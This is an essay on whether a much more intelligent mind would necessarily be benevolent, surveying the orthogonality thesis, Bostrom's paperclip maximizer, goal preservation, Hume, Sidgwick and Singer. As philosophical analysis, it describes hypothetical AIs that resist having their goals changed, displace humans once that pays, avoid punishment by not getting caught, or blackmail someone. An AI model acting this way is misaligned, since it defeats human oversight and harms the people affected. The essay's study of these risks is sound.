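# Whether a Much Larger Mind Would Necessarily Be Benevolent

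## The argument that a larger mind would be kinder

Philosophers have long asked whether knowledge makes its owner good, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now ask this about minds far greater than any human's. A *larger mind* is one that can model the world, foresee results and plan much better than any human, whatever it is made of. Writers on AI usually call such a mind a "superintelligence". *Benevolence* is caring about the good of others for its own sake, and acting on that concern. Some people expect a larger mind to be benevolent because it would consider everything relevant, including the distant results of its acts, while humans see only what is near. Others reply that such a mind could pursue a narrow or harmful goal with great skill.

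The hopeful view is an old one. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that virtue is a kind of knowledge and that no one does wrong knowingly, and Kant grounded moral agency in rationality. Many AI safety researchers now hold that a smarter machine need not be more ethical, and *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) lists both philosophers among those who disagree.

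### The argument in steps

People who find the idea natural seldom write it out. In full it goes roughly like this:

1. A larger mind sees more than a smaller one: more of space and time, more of other creatures' lives, more of what its own acts will lead to.
2. Seen widely and over the long run, cruelty and selfishness are mistaken.
3. A mind acts on what it sees.
4. So a larger mind is benevolent.

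Most people have seen at home how a wider view can make someone kinder. Two children fight over a blue cup and for a few minutes can think of nothing else. Their father sees that there is another blue cup in the dishwasher, that the younger child has not slept, and that both will have forgotten the fight by lunch. He is patient with both of them and does not compete for the cup. Anyone who has been the child and later the parent has felt their temper improve as their view widened, and can easily imagine a mind that stands to adults as adults stand to children.

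The father's wider view explains why the quarrel does not absorb him, but he is kind because he loves his children and has no use for the blue cup. An older cousin who wanted the cup could see everything the father sees, and would know that the tired child is easier to talk into giving it up.

The halo effect may add to the argument's appeal. Psychologists have found that people judge each other on moral character and competence, and that their impression of one affects their impression of the other. Myers and Everett cite an experiment in which participants rated people who had behaved immorally as less competent, even while saying that character should be irrelevant to the job. In another study they cite, however, participants associated superhuman mental ability with immorality when that ability came from neurotechnology. Myers and Everett allow that intelligence and morality may be causally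 linked in humans because of how humans evolved, but they see no such reason to expect the link in machines.

### From scope of view to scope of concern

Step 1 is about a mind's *scope of view*, which is how much of space, time and other creatures' lives it can represent and foresee. Step 4 is about its *scope of concern*, which is how much of what it represents it also cares about for its own sake. A mind can't care about what it can't represent at all, so wide concern requires a wide view. But the argument needs the converse, that a wide view brings wide concern, which is much less obvious. For example, a slaughterhouse designer may understand the fear of cattle better than most vegetarians do without caring more about the cattle.

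Distinguishing final goals from instrumental ones helps show where the gap lies. An agent wants a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* only as a means to something else, as most people want money for what it buys. Neither kind of goal requires the agent to have feelings. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung takes a system's goals to be, roughly, whatever motivates its behavior or the states it wants to achieve. He thinks a thin notion of goal, one that picks out patterns in behavior, can cover both present AI systems and far more powerful ones.

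"Mistaken" in step 2 can mean that cruelty is a poor means, because it makes enemies or destroys things the cruel agent will need later. A mind that sees further will then give up cruelty, but it will stay kind only as long as kindness serves its other goals. Its kindness is therefore instrumental, which falls short of benevolence. "Mistaken" can also mean that cruelty rests on an error about what matters, since another creature's pain is as bad as one's own. On this reading the conclusion is benevolence, but only if a mind that grasps the point is also moved by it. Dung denies that it must be moved. A superintelligence might be the best there is at answering "What ought I to do?", and might write excellent ethics papers, without caring about doing what it ought.

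So the argument is missing a premise, namely that as a mind comes to represent more of the good of others, it also comes to care about more of that good for its own sake. Most of the dispute is about this premise.

### Who has made the argument about AI

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) catalogs reasons people give for not worrying about advanced AI. Its entry "Superintelligence is Benevolence" begins with an observation Yampolskiy credits to the psychologist Steven Pinker, that humans became less violent and more inclusive as they advanced culturally and intellectually. Some writers extend this trend to machines, including Mark Waser in *Wisdom Does Imply Benevolence* (2011). Waser's title reverses that of an earlier paper, *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (Fox and Shulman, 2010), which considered three ways intelligence might lead to good conduct: kindness as a useful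 means, a lasting kindly disposition, and valuing human welfare in itself. Fox and Shulman judged that none could be relied on unless designers built for it.

Yampolskiy agrees with Fox and Shulman, and thinks the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis directly demonstrates their point. The thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. But this comes close to simply denying the argument's conclusion, so the thesis needs its own defense before it can be used to refute the argument.

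Pinker's own remarks about AI are more cautious than the extrapolation. As Shermer (2017) quotes him, he thinks it equally possible that AI will be "fully capable of solving problems, but with no desire to annihilate innocents". He is describing a possible outcome, in which AI lacks malice but is not necessarily kind.

In an article for the investment firm Walter Scott, Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, describes AI as passing through infancy and a teenage stage before reaching adulthood around 2037. He predicts that when humans tell an adult machine to attack their enemy, it will instead settle the matter by talking to the enemy's machine for a microsecond. When Thought Economics asked him whether AI can be made benevolent, he answered that the smartest being on Earth is life itself, and that life "creates with abundance, not with scarcity". But life also created parasites such as the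 tapeworm, so it is hard to see how the record of evolution supports him.

### The Chorost exchange

The best-known popular exchange on the subject also centers on evolution. In 2016 the science writer Michael Chorost published *Let Artificial Intelligence Evolve* in the online magazine Slate, which SelfAwarePatterns' *Let artificial intelligence evolve?* (2016) quotes at length. Chorost argues that an AI would have to want something to threaten humanity, that wanting requires feeling, and that today's software feels nothing. In his view, engineers could create a machine with sensations only by letting robots evolve in an environment "lethally complex" enough to kill off the ineffective ones. Once the robots had sensations, they could have moral intuitions, at first on the order of "energy is good", later perhaps reciprocity and an aversion to harming kin. They would also live among humans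 who punish bad behavior and control the economy, so to survive they would have to develop a human-like moral sense and step onto what Chorost calls the "escalator of reason", as humans did when they grew less violent.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published a rebuttal within days. *When AI Journalism Goes Bad* (Conn, 2016) argues that a system does not need feelings to pursue a goal. A robot whose program ranks reaching its destination above keeping to the path will go around an obstacle, and AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion, played to win without caring about winning. Chorost may be right about the word "want", but the robot can reach its destination without wanting to.

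Conn points out that any child also learns to avoid punishment by not getting caught. Humans also cannot punish harm they don't recognize, and a superintelligence's acts might be too complex for them to see the harm. Even if every machine eventually climbed the escalator, Chorost does not explain how humans would survive the violent early stages.

The point about punishment is the strongest objection, because it gets stronger as the mind gets larger. *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010) summarizes a 2010 talk in which Joshua Fox made the point in general form. Fox argued that kindness as a means depends on the power of others to monitor, punish and reward, and that humans may have no such power over a superintelligence. Chorost writes of a "nascent" AI in a world that humans dominate. He may well have explained why a small artificial mind would behave well, but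 his explanation may not apply to a much larger one.

The blog SelfAwarePatterns agrees with Chorost that a machine without desires has no motive to take over the world, but disagrees with him about evolution. It argues that nobody can predict what would evolve in a lethally complex environment. The result might have the morality of a shark, a successful animal that eats its siblings in the womb. In the comments, the blogger adds that foresight serves whatever motives are already there. Moral agents can use it to choose better, while others can use it to pursue their own interests and hide that they are doing so.

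### How strong a claim

People who say that a larger mind would be kind may mean any of three things, and an objection that refutes one may not refute the others.

People who argue that a larger mind would be kinder may mean that a malevolent one is inconceivable, as a married bachelor is. *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* (Pearce, 2019) comes closest to this claim. David Pearce, a philosopher who wants technology to abolish suffering, grants that intelligence and benevolence look unrelated at first. Some sociopaths score well on IQ tests, and they know that their victims suffer but do not care. Pearce thinks their knowledge is defective. He compares fuller knowledge to mirror-touch synesthesia, a condition in which people feel on their own bodies the touch they see others receive. He argues that a "full-spectrum" superintelligence would grasp every creature's experience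 at least that vividly, and that nobody who feels another's pain as their own can wantonly cause it. He adds that, by this standard, all humans may be "quasi-sociopaths".

Pearce reaches his conclusion by setting a high bar for full understanding, so he shows at most that one sort of larger mind would be kind. He describes a "zombie" AI, one with no experience at all, that might turn the world's matter into bliss or misery with no insight into what it was doing. Such a machine can model, foresee and plan, so it too is a larger mind. A commenter on the page, G Gordon Worley III, objected that the argument works only if a superintelligence models others with the same machinery it uses to model itself, as humans do. The reply conceded that a zombie AI could "take over the world" and maintained only that it would not be full-spectrum.

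A more modest claim is that a malevolent or uncaring larger mind is conceivable but could not arise, or could not last. Cannon leans this way, though he agrees with Fox that nobody should count on it. He doubts that a mind would count as superintelligent if it destroyed the conditions for its own goal, for example by winning at chess in a way that ended chess. He also doubts that a mind too inflexible to revise its goals could survive the pressures that made humans more benevolent. The first doubt rules out careless minds, but not one that kept only the chessboard, a few opponents and the power supply. The appeal to selection pressures is equally disputable. *The Superwisdom Thesis*, a forum post, predicts that competition will produce wise superintelligence whatever policymakers do. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, also starts from competition but expects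 selfish agents to win, because an AI that follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks it.

The weakest claim is only that a larger mind is unlikely to be unkind. Another forum post, *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, concedes that a superintelligence with alien goals is possible in principle, but argues that one descended from today's language models would carry human values in its deep structure. Dung cites a similar but more careful argument from the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that sensitivity to evidence and sensitivity to moral considerations may grow from a common root, so that a machine good at one would tend to be good at the other. Dung notes that this would go against the spirit of the orthogonality thesis but not its letter.

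One coherent description of a malevolent larger mind refutes the claim that such a mind is inconceivable, but it doesn't refute the other two claims. To refute the claim that such a mind could not arise or last, a critic has to show how it would do both. Only evidence about how minds actually form can settle how likely it is, and that is probably the most important question for anyone deciding whether to build a larger mind.

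### Kind to whom

Benevolence toward all sentient beings also differs from friendliness to humans, so a benevolent superintelligence might not be safe for us. Pearce argues that a mind that cared impartially would favor humans no more than it would favor "Aryans", and he finds it unclear why it would want "omnivorous killer apes" to keep walking the Earth in their present form. It might rebuild a person's matter into a "blissful smart angel", which he does not count as hurting them. Dung allows in a footnote that a morally adequate superintelligence might bring about human extinction if extinction were morally good, in which case humans probably ought not to resist.

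Indifference also differs from malice, because an indifferent mind has no final goal that concerns others, while a malicious one wants them to suffer. Yampolskiy records an argument called "Let's Gamble", which holds that only a small share of possible minds are malevolent, so humanity might get a neutral or kind one by luck. He thinks this is a poor bet, and a large part of the problem is that a neutral mind would not necessarily be safe. In a talk that Cannon summarizes, Fox observed that humans can survive in only a narrow set of the possible arrangements of the universe's atoms. A powerful mind that rearranged those atoms for its own purposes, even without ill will, would probably produce an arrangement in which humans could not survive.

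### The eight cases

Eight cases test the step from a wide view to a wide concern:

1. Bostrom's paperclip maximizer is an imagined superintelligence that understands the whole world and uses all of it to make paperclips.
2. The moral philosophers Henry Sidgwick and Peter Singer hold that reason can bring a thinker to "the point of view of the universe", from which no one's good counts for more than anyone else's.
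3. Two models describe minds whose range of concern grows as the minds themselves grow.
4. The philosopher Steve Petersen imagines a paperclip maker that has to learn what its goal is.
5. A far-sighted mind lives among weaker neighbors, and the theory of repeated games gives the conditions under which cooperating with them pays.
6. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger imagines a superintelligence that is benevolent from the start and concludes, out of compassion, that it would be better if no one existed to suffer.
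7. Studies of people bear on whether intelligence and a wider view go with kinder behavior.
8. Tests of language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, bear on whether the more capable ones behave better.

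## The paperclip maximizer: a wide view that serves a narrow goal

The best-known case for the orthogonality thesis is a thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips. In an early version, from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, leaving it with the sole goal of manufacturing as many paperclips as possible. The machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists every attempt to change its goal.

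The paperclip maximizer is an extreme case of a mind whose understanding is much wider than its concerns. It has to understand anything that might affect the supply of paperclips, which at its scale includes geology, human politics and the lifetimes of stars. It has to understand people especially well, since they might try to stop it, but it cares only about paperclips. Bostrom grants that, so far as ethics is a matter of reasoning and evidence, a superintelligence would answer ethical questions more accurately than humans do. So the maximizer might understand why killing is wrong better than any philosopher does, but have no goal that this knowledge serves.

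Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, warns against reading human motives into minds that may not share them, and borrows an illustration from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Old science fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and probably didn't consider whether a giant insect would. Expecting a very clever machine to find paperclips boring may be a similar projection. An alien would at least have evolved, so it might care about food, injury or its young. An artificial mind need not care about any of these, and its only goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

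### The thesis and its caveats

Bostrom generalizes from such cases by imagining a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. The orthogonality thesis holds that agents can "freely vary" along both axes, so nearly every point on the graph represents an agent that could exist. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. The thesis is plausible on that definition because such skills are useful for almost any end. For example, someone who reads maps well can find the quickest route to a hospital or the quickest route out of town after robbing a bank.

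The words "more or less" in the thesis cover a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have the memory to hold a complicated goal. A goal also has to connect with an agent's decisions to count as its goal, and that takes some processing power. A mind that urgently wanted to be stupid and could rewrite itself might not stay intelligent for long. None of these rules out the paperclip maximizer, because its goal is simple and easier to reach with more intelligence.

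Bostrom's argument depends more on the narrow definition of intelligence than on the exceptions. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to those on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at planning his week. Bostrom treats morality the same way. Even if there are moral facts that every fully rational agent would grasp and act on, a machine could lack whatever faculty that requires and still plan well enough to greatly influence the world. Pearce would not count this machine as full-spectrum, but it would still be a larger mind.

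### Hume on reason and ends

The idea that reason serves goals without setting them is much older than AI. Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), argues that reason alone can never move anyone to act. Some reasoning is abstract, like arithmetic, and people use it only for a further purpose. A merchant, for example, adds up an account to find out what he owes. Other reasoning concerns causes and effects, and people use it to work out how to get what they want or avoid what they fear, but learning that one thing causes another will not move someone who is indifferent to both.

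Hume adds that a passion such as anger does not represent anything, any more than thirst does, so it can't be true or false. Reason concerns only truth and falsehood. It can correct a desire when the desire rests on a mistaken belief, or when the person has chosen means that will not work. If Hume longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, for example, the longing stops once someone convinces him that it is not. A desire that involves no such mistake is not contrary to reason. Hume's most famous example is preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

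In the less famous sentence that follows, Hume writes that it is equally consistent with reason to choose one's own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest unease. By his argument, a saint and a paperclip maximizer could reason equally well, so it gives no support to the idea that intelligence makes a mind selfish or cold.

Hume also explains why people credit reason with kindness. Some passions are calm, and he lists benevolence and kindness to children among them. Because these passions cause no disturbance, people mistake them for conclusions of reason. This fits the father who watches his children fight over a blue cup. His calm seems to come from his wider view, but on Hume's account his affection makes him kind, and the wider view only helps him see how to act on it.

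Many philosophers reject Hume's theory, and Bostrom does not depend on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a machine might have another desire strong enough to override them. It might also become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Or its design might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to what humans call beliefs and desires, though it still steers the world toward a goal. If any one of these is possible, the orthogonality thesis can be true even if Hume's theory is false.

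### Why the maximizer would keep its goal

None of this prevents the maximizer from asking whether paperclips are worth making. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, works out what would happen if it did. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Something prompts the maximizer to compare its goal with another, such as preserving ecosystems.
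2. To compare them, it needs a standard that makes one goal better than the other.
3. It has not changed its goal yet, so its standard is still the number of paperclips.
4. It predicts the results. If it keeps its goal, a very capable machine will spend the future making paperclips. If it switches, the same machine will spend the future protecting forests.
5. Keeping the goal leads to more paperclips, so it keeps the goal.

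This is called *goal preservation*. An agent has a reason to keep its current final goal, because changing it would make that goal less likely to be met. The maximizer can reflect, and more intelligence only improves the prediction in step 4. It can also change its instrumental goals, and will do so whenever it learns of a better way to make paperclips.

The argument applies to good goals as well as bad ones. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom used it to reassure readers that a friendly superintelligence would want to stay friendly, just as a true friend would not want to become someone who would hurt you. If designers got the goal right, they would not have to worry that the machine would deliberately abandon it.

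Bostrom lists several exceptions. An agent might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others inspect the change, so that they will trust it enough to make deals. It might have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. It might drop part of a complicated goal because storing that part would take more resources than it is ever likely to justify. Humans change their final goals too. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake.

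Häggström's example of an exception is a kidnapping. An even more powerful AI, one that cares about ecosystems, captures the maximizer and reads its code. The captor threatens to smash the maximizer and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer adopts ecosystem preservation as its own goal. If the maximizer agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The maximizer works out that agreeing leads to more paperclips, and rewrites itself. Its concern has gone from narrow to wide, but because a stronger mind already had the wide concern. A captor who loved paperclips could use the same kind of threat to turn a kind machine into a maximizer.

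The more serious limit is that goal preservation applies only to a mind with a definite top goal. Bostrom says that humans, with their many competing drives and ideals, may not have one, so the reasoning need not apply to them or to an artificial mind with a similar mix of motives. The five steps also do not cover a maximizer that has to learn what its goal is, like the one Petersen imagines.

### How a longer view can make a mind more harmful

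Goal preservation explains why the maximizer would keep wanting paperclips, but not why that would hurt anyone. A calculation shows how foresight can lead to harm. Suppose the maximizer has two plans. Under Plan A, it leaves humans alone and makes 10⁹ clips a year. Under Plan B, it makes no clips for 100 years while it displaces humans and builds on their land, and then makes 10¹² clips a year.

| Years the maximizer looks ahead | Clips under Plan A | Clips under Plan B |
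|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 0 |
| 100 | 10¹¹ | 0 |
| 101 | about 10¹¹ | 10¹² |
| 1,000 | 10¹² | 9 × 10¹⁴ |

A maximizer that looks 50 years ahead chooses Plan A, and its human neighbors might well think it considerate. One that looks 1,000 years ahead chooses Plan B, which yields 900 times as many clips and overtakes Plan A about five weeks after its factories open. Both machines have the same goal and care equally little about humans, but the one that looks further ahead displaces them.

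Over 1,000 years, Plan B has the higher expected total as long as its chance of success is better than 1 in 900, even if failure would mean producing no clips at all.

To choose Plan B, the maximizer must care about distant clips as well as foresee them. A *discount factor* is the weight, between 0 and 1, given to a payoff one step later relative to the same payoff now. If the steps are years, the discount factor is *d* and the future is unlimited, then Plan B is worth 1,000 × *d*¹⁰⁰ times as much as Plan A, so it wins only if *d* is above about 0.933. A maximizer with a discount factor of 0.9 would leave humans alone even if it foresaw the whole thousand years in detail.

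Impatience protects humans only weakly, however, because a more capable machine does not have to wait as long. If it could displace humans in 10 years, it would choose Plan B with any discount factor above about 0.5. Bostrom also points out that discounting need not stop a machine from expanding forever. The resources that a space probe will gather in 100 million years have a tiny present value, but so do the resources needed to launch it then.

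The figures in the example are arbitrary, and others would give the opposite result. If human engineers made the factories much more productive, a longer view would favor keeping the engineers. Bostrom expects trouble because of the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that some instrumental goals, such as survival, better technology and more resources, are useful for almost any final goal. Even a machine that wanted only 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had 32. Bostrom allows that people might arrange things so that a machine with a useless goal could best achieve it by promoting human welfare. But once the machine expected to do better by destroying humans, its behavior would "instantly take a sinister turn". In the example, the machine could take that turn just by looking further ahead, without any change in its circumstances.

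### Would a general intelligence question its goal?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the maximizer combines two kinds of intelligence that do not belong together. (Michael Cannon, the philosopher, is not the Cannon who summarized Fox's talk.) They reconstruct the standard case for AI risk from two premises, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine needs general intelligence, like a human's but greater, to escape human control, while the orthogonality thesis is true of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. If the meaning changes, the conclusion does not follow from the premises.

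Müller and Cannon's best argument concerns what they call frames. A chess program processes only what happens on its board, so it threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to step outside the game and notice that it runs on electricity and that people control the supply. Müller and Cannon take this ability to move to a wider frame as a mark of general intelligence, and they ask why it should not extend to ethics. Their example is AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, vastly improved Go program. Writers who warn about AI suppose it could realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Yet they seem to suppose it could never realize that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon consider this distinction arbitrary.

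Häggström replies that an agent can consider a thought without accepting it. Any intelligent agent can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and the more intelligent it is, the less likely it is to agree. One thought on Müller and Cannon's list is that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. If "utility" means games of Go won, the program will consider the thought and correctly reject it. If the thought means that killing all humans would reduce the world's balance of pleasure over suffering, the program may well accept it, but Häggström expects its reaction to be roughly "Yes, but so what". So the program can have every thought on the list, but only some of them bear on its goal, and that distinction is not arbitrary.

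Müller and Cannon also argue from experience that people reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result. An adult playing chess with a young child, for example, may step back, see that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win. But this adult already cared about the child, and stepping back reminded him of that. A paperclip maximizer that steps back has no such goal to find. Much human moral reflection probably works this way, with one value correcting another, though it is hard to show that all of it does. Someone who starts to care about farm animals after reading an argument may be extending an old concern about suffering, or may have acquired a new one.

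Häggström takes the second possibility seriously and sets out what would have to be true for great intelligence to force a mind to be good. Moral realism would have to be true, meaning that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to learn those truths, and learning them would have to compel it to act on them. He calls these conditions together the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and philosophers dispute every part of it. The last part is stronger than ordinary moral internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act to be right necessarily brings some motive to do it. Even if internalism is true, a maximizer might have some motive to spare humans and a much stronger one to make paperclips.

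The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the maximizer could not rise above its narrow view, see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips, and change its goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did this had never had the goal of maximizing paperclips. Its goal had been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This answer assumes that a mind can keep a final goal like maximizing paperclips however much it learns, which the Tall Order denies. Häggström concedes "a bit of circularity" here. The argument from goal preservation therefore can't refute someone who accepts the Tall Order, though it shows how much else that person has to accept.

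The two positions are extremes, and Häggström describes what lies between them with an idea he credits to Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI risk. Each possible final goal is a point in a space. As a mind revises its goal, it traces a path through the space, and the path may settle at a convergence point, a goal that the mind no longer revises. Most points are possible convergence points if the orthogonality thesis is right, whereas the Tall Order allows only one, the goal that morality prescribes. There might also be a moderate number, in which case a mind's starting goal would determine where it ended up, and designers would need to start it in the right region. A larger mind would necessarily be benevolent only if every convergence point it could reach were a benevolent goal, and so were every goal it passed through once it was powerful enough to do harm.

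### Does intelligence need values?

More recently, Heylighen (2026) objected to the idea that a mind could be both very intelligent and devoted to one goal. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, he argues that intelligence depends on values, because a mind uses them to decide what to pay attention to. Without values, it faces the *frame problem*, by which he means the impossibility of examining every sequence of events that might matter. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are some 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences. This is more than the number of particles in the universe, and the real world is far more complex than chess.

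Animals cope because evolution has given them filters. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. Heylighen thinks language models cope because they learned from human writing what people find relevant, and learned human values along with it. If asked to design a system that maximizes paperclip production, a language model will consider machinery and materials. He puts the probability that it would suggest using human flesh at zero. A machine that judged everything by its effect on the paperclip total would have no such filter. To eliminate every obstacle, it would have to list hurricanes, termites, rust, meteorites and each human being, and then work out how its remedies affected one another, such as how replacing wood with metal to keep out termites would create a risk of rust.

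This is a good argument against a perfect maximizer, because no physical machine could compare all possible futures and pick the best. But a machine can do harm without finding the best plan, just as humans have driven many species to extinction without first listing every obstacle. In the example above, Plan B only has to beat Plan A, and a 1 in 100 chance of success would be more than enough.

The argument is much weaker against harmful values. A filter has to pick out what is relevant to a mind's goals, and it can do this for cruel or trivial goals too. Chess programs beat the best humans while examining far fewer than 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences. They do this by evaluating positions only for how promising they are for winning. Heylighen himself writes that natural selection promotes selfishness, and he traces history's wars, coups and poisonings to the same competitive drive. To seize power, a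 would-be Roman emperor had to solve the frame problem well enough to notice which general was wavering and which guard needed money.

Heylighen could reply that only a filter as rich as the human one works in the open world, and that machines can get such a filter only from human writing. But a mind can learn what people value without sharing those values, as a con artist does. Heylighen worries that an AI trying to keep a user from being fired might look for evidence to blackmail the user's boss, and he wants training to prevent this. That training would be unnecessary if the values absorbed from human writing reliably ruled out harmful means. He also concedes that AI agents able to copy themselves and compete could evolve values that conflict with human ones, for example by competing with humans for electricity. His argument therefore rules out a great intelligence with no values, but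 he accepts that one with harmful values is possible.

### Possible and likely

If the thought experiment succeeds, it proves that a larger mind with a narrow and harmful goal is possible, which is enough to refute the claim that a larger mind must be benevolent. Goal preservation adds a reason to think that such a mind could keep its goal. Neither point shows how often anyone would build one. Bostrom says in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that it might still be hard in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal.

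Bostrom separately claims that it is "probably technically easier" to build a superintelligence that cares only about the digits of pi than one that cares about human welfare, because the first goal is so much simpler. This was a reasonable guess in 2012. Heylighen's account of language models gives a reason to doubt it, since a system that learns from human writing picks up human preferences whether or not anyone spells them out, and keeping it to a single simple goal might take extra work. Bostrom had similarly noted that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit the person's motives, though copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. A language model imitates people's writing rather than copying their brains, so it is less clear how much of their motivation it inherits.

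Häggström is skeptical of the Tall Order but thinks nobody should be certain that it is false. If its probability is between zero and one, it lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe without removing it. He estimates that risk at around 10 percent over the next hundred years, for reasons he gives elsewhere. Such an estimate could not be derived from the paperclip maximizer. Someone who fully accepts the thought experiment can still expect the larger minds that people actually build to be kind, but needs a reason other than their size.

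## Sidgwick and Singer: the point of view of the universe

Henry Sidgwick, who taught philosophy at Cambridge in the late nineteenth century, disagreed with Hume's view that reason can tell people how to get what they want but never what to want. He thought anyone who reflects carefully can see that other people's good matters as much as their own, much as they can see that equal sums stay equal when the same number is added to both. If he was right, every rational mind has a reason to be kind, whatever goal its makers gave it.

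Sidgwick meant this to hold for minds in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004) quotes his view that someone who morally approves of an act believes it is "really" right and that no other mind could disapprove of it "without error". On this view, a superintelligence that saw nothing wrong with turning people into paperclips would be mistaken, just as it would be if it got a sum wrong.

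### From one's own future to other people

Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, argues roughly as follows:

1. A person's good on the whole consists of the goods of all the different moments of their life.
2. A moment does not matter more just because it comes sooner. Apart from differences in certainty, a rational person cares about later as much as now.
3. In the same way, universal good consists of the goods of all individuals, human or otherwise sentient.
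4. From "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", then, one individual's good matters no more than another's, unless more good is likely to come about in one case than in the other.
5. A rational being ought to aim at good in general, so far as it can bring it about, and not only at one part of it.
6. So each of us ought to care about anyone else's good as much as our own, except where it is smaller, or where we are less able to know about it or bring it about.

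Sidgwick thinks steps 4 and 5 are self-evident, and step 6 follows from them. Someone who goes to the dentist today to avoid a worse toothache next month is already acting on step 2. Applying step 4 would mean thinking of a stranger's toothache the way they think of their own next month.

The paperclip maximizer shows how much the argument depends on the move from one's own good to everyone's. A maximizer with a discount factor of 1 values future paperclips as much as present ones, just as people should value their own happiness according to step 2. But being impartial between times does not make it impartial between itself and others.

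A mind's size matters most to the exception in step 6. Sidgwick thought that humans should mostly look after the people close to them, because in practice they can do the most good that way. A larger mind could know what a stranger on another continent needs and could probably provide it, so it would have much less excuse for neglecting strangers, though this would matter only to a mind that already accepted the duty to help them.

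Sidgwick found a similar gap in an argument by the utilitarian John Stuart Mill. Mill had reasoned that each person's happiness is a good to that person, so the general happiness is a good to everyone taken together. Sidgwick replied that many people's desires, each for a different part of the general happiness, do not add up to anyone's desire for the whole. A larger mind might know exactly what eight billion people want, but knowing this is not the same as wanting them to get it. Sidgwick thought only the principle of benevolence, which he considered self-evident, could fill the gap in Mill's argument.

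### Singer's escalator of reason

In *The Expanding Circle*, the philosopher Peter Singer (1981) describes how creatures that began to reason for selfish purposes might end up with Sidgwick's principle. He compares starting to reason to stepping onto an escalator whose top is out of sight, which is the source of Chorost's "escalator of reason." For example, people may have started counting to keep track of their goats, but anyone who can count can also ask whether there is a largest prime number. The answer has nothing to do with goats or with what anyone wants it to be.

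On Singer's account, altruism began as a drive to protect relatives and neighbors, and reasoning extended it. Suppose a woman takes more than her share of the food and the rest of her group asks why. "Because I want it" gives them no reason to accept what she did. "Because I am nursing a baby" might, but it would also justify anyone else nursing a baby in taking more. To persuade the others, she has to find a reason that they can accept from their own position, and in doing so she begins to think of herself as one person among many. She can then notice that her group is one group among many. Singer thinks she has no good reason to stop extending this reasoning until she gives equal weight to the interests of every being that has interests.

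Hendrycks notes that some people expect AI systems, as they advance, to widen their concern in the same way, but Singer's argument may not lead every reasoner to such wide concern.

One difficulty is that people can be consistent without being impartial. A nationalist can hold that everyone should put their own country first, and an egoist can hold that everyone should look after themselves. Neither asks for a special exemption. Sidgwick had a separate principle for this kind of consistency, that what is right for me is right for anyone like me in similar circumstances. He said this principle did not give complete guidance, and he needed the further principle of benevolence to reach equal concern.

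Another is that the woman started reasoning this way because she had to answer to her neighbors. A superintelligence that doesn't need anyone's agreement might never have to justify itself. It might also give justifications without believing them, like a mayor who praises the public benefits of a new road because it will raise the value of his own land. People who keep giving impartial reasons may come to believe them, partly because they dislike feeling like hypocrites, and this could explain much of the moral progress that Singer describes. But this would only work on a mind that had some dislike of hypocrisy.

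### Why Sidgwick could not refute the egoist

An egoist, in Sidgwick's sense, thinks that each person's only ultimately reasonable aim is their own happiness. Sidgwick thought that whether you can argue with an egoist depends on how he states his view. If he says that nature designed him to seek his own happiness, he is claiming that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe. You can then point out that his neighbor's equal happiness must be just as good. But if he says only that he ought to seek his own happiness, he has made no claim about what is good from that point of view, and you can only show him that being kind will make him happier. He may then promote other people's happiness, but only as a means to his own.

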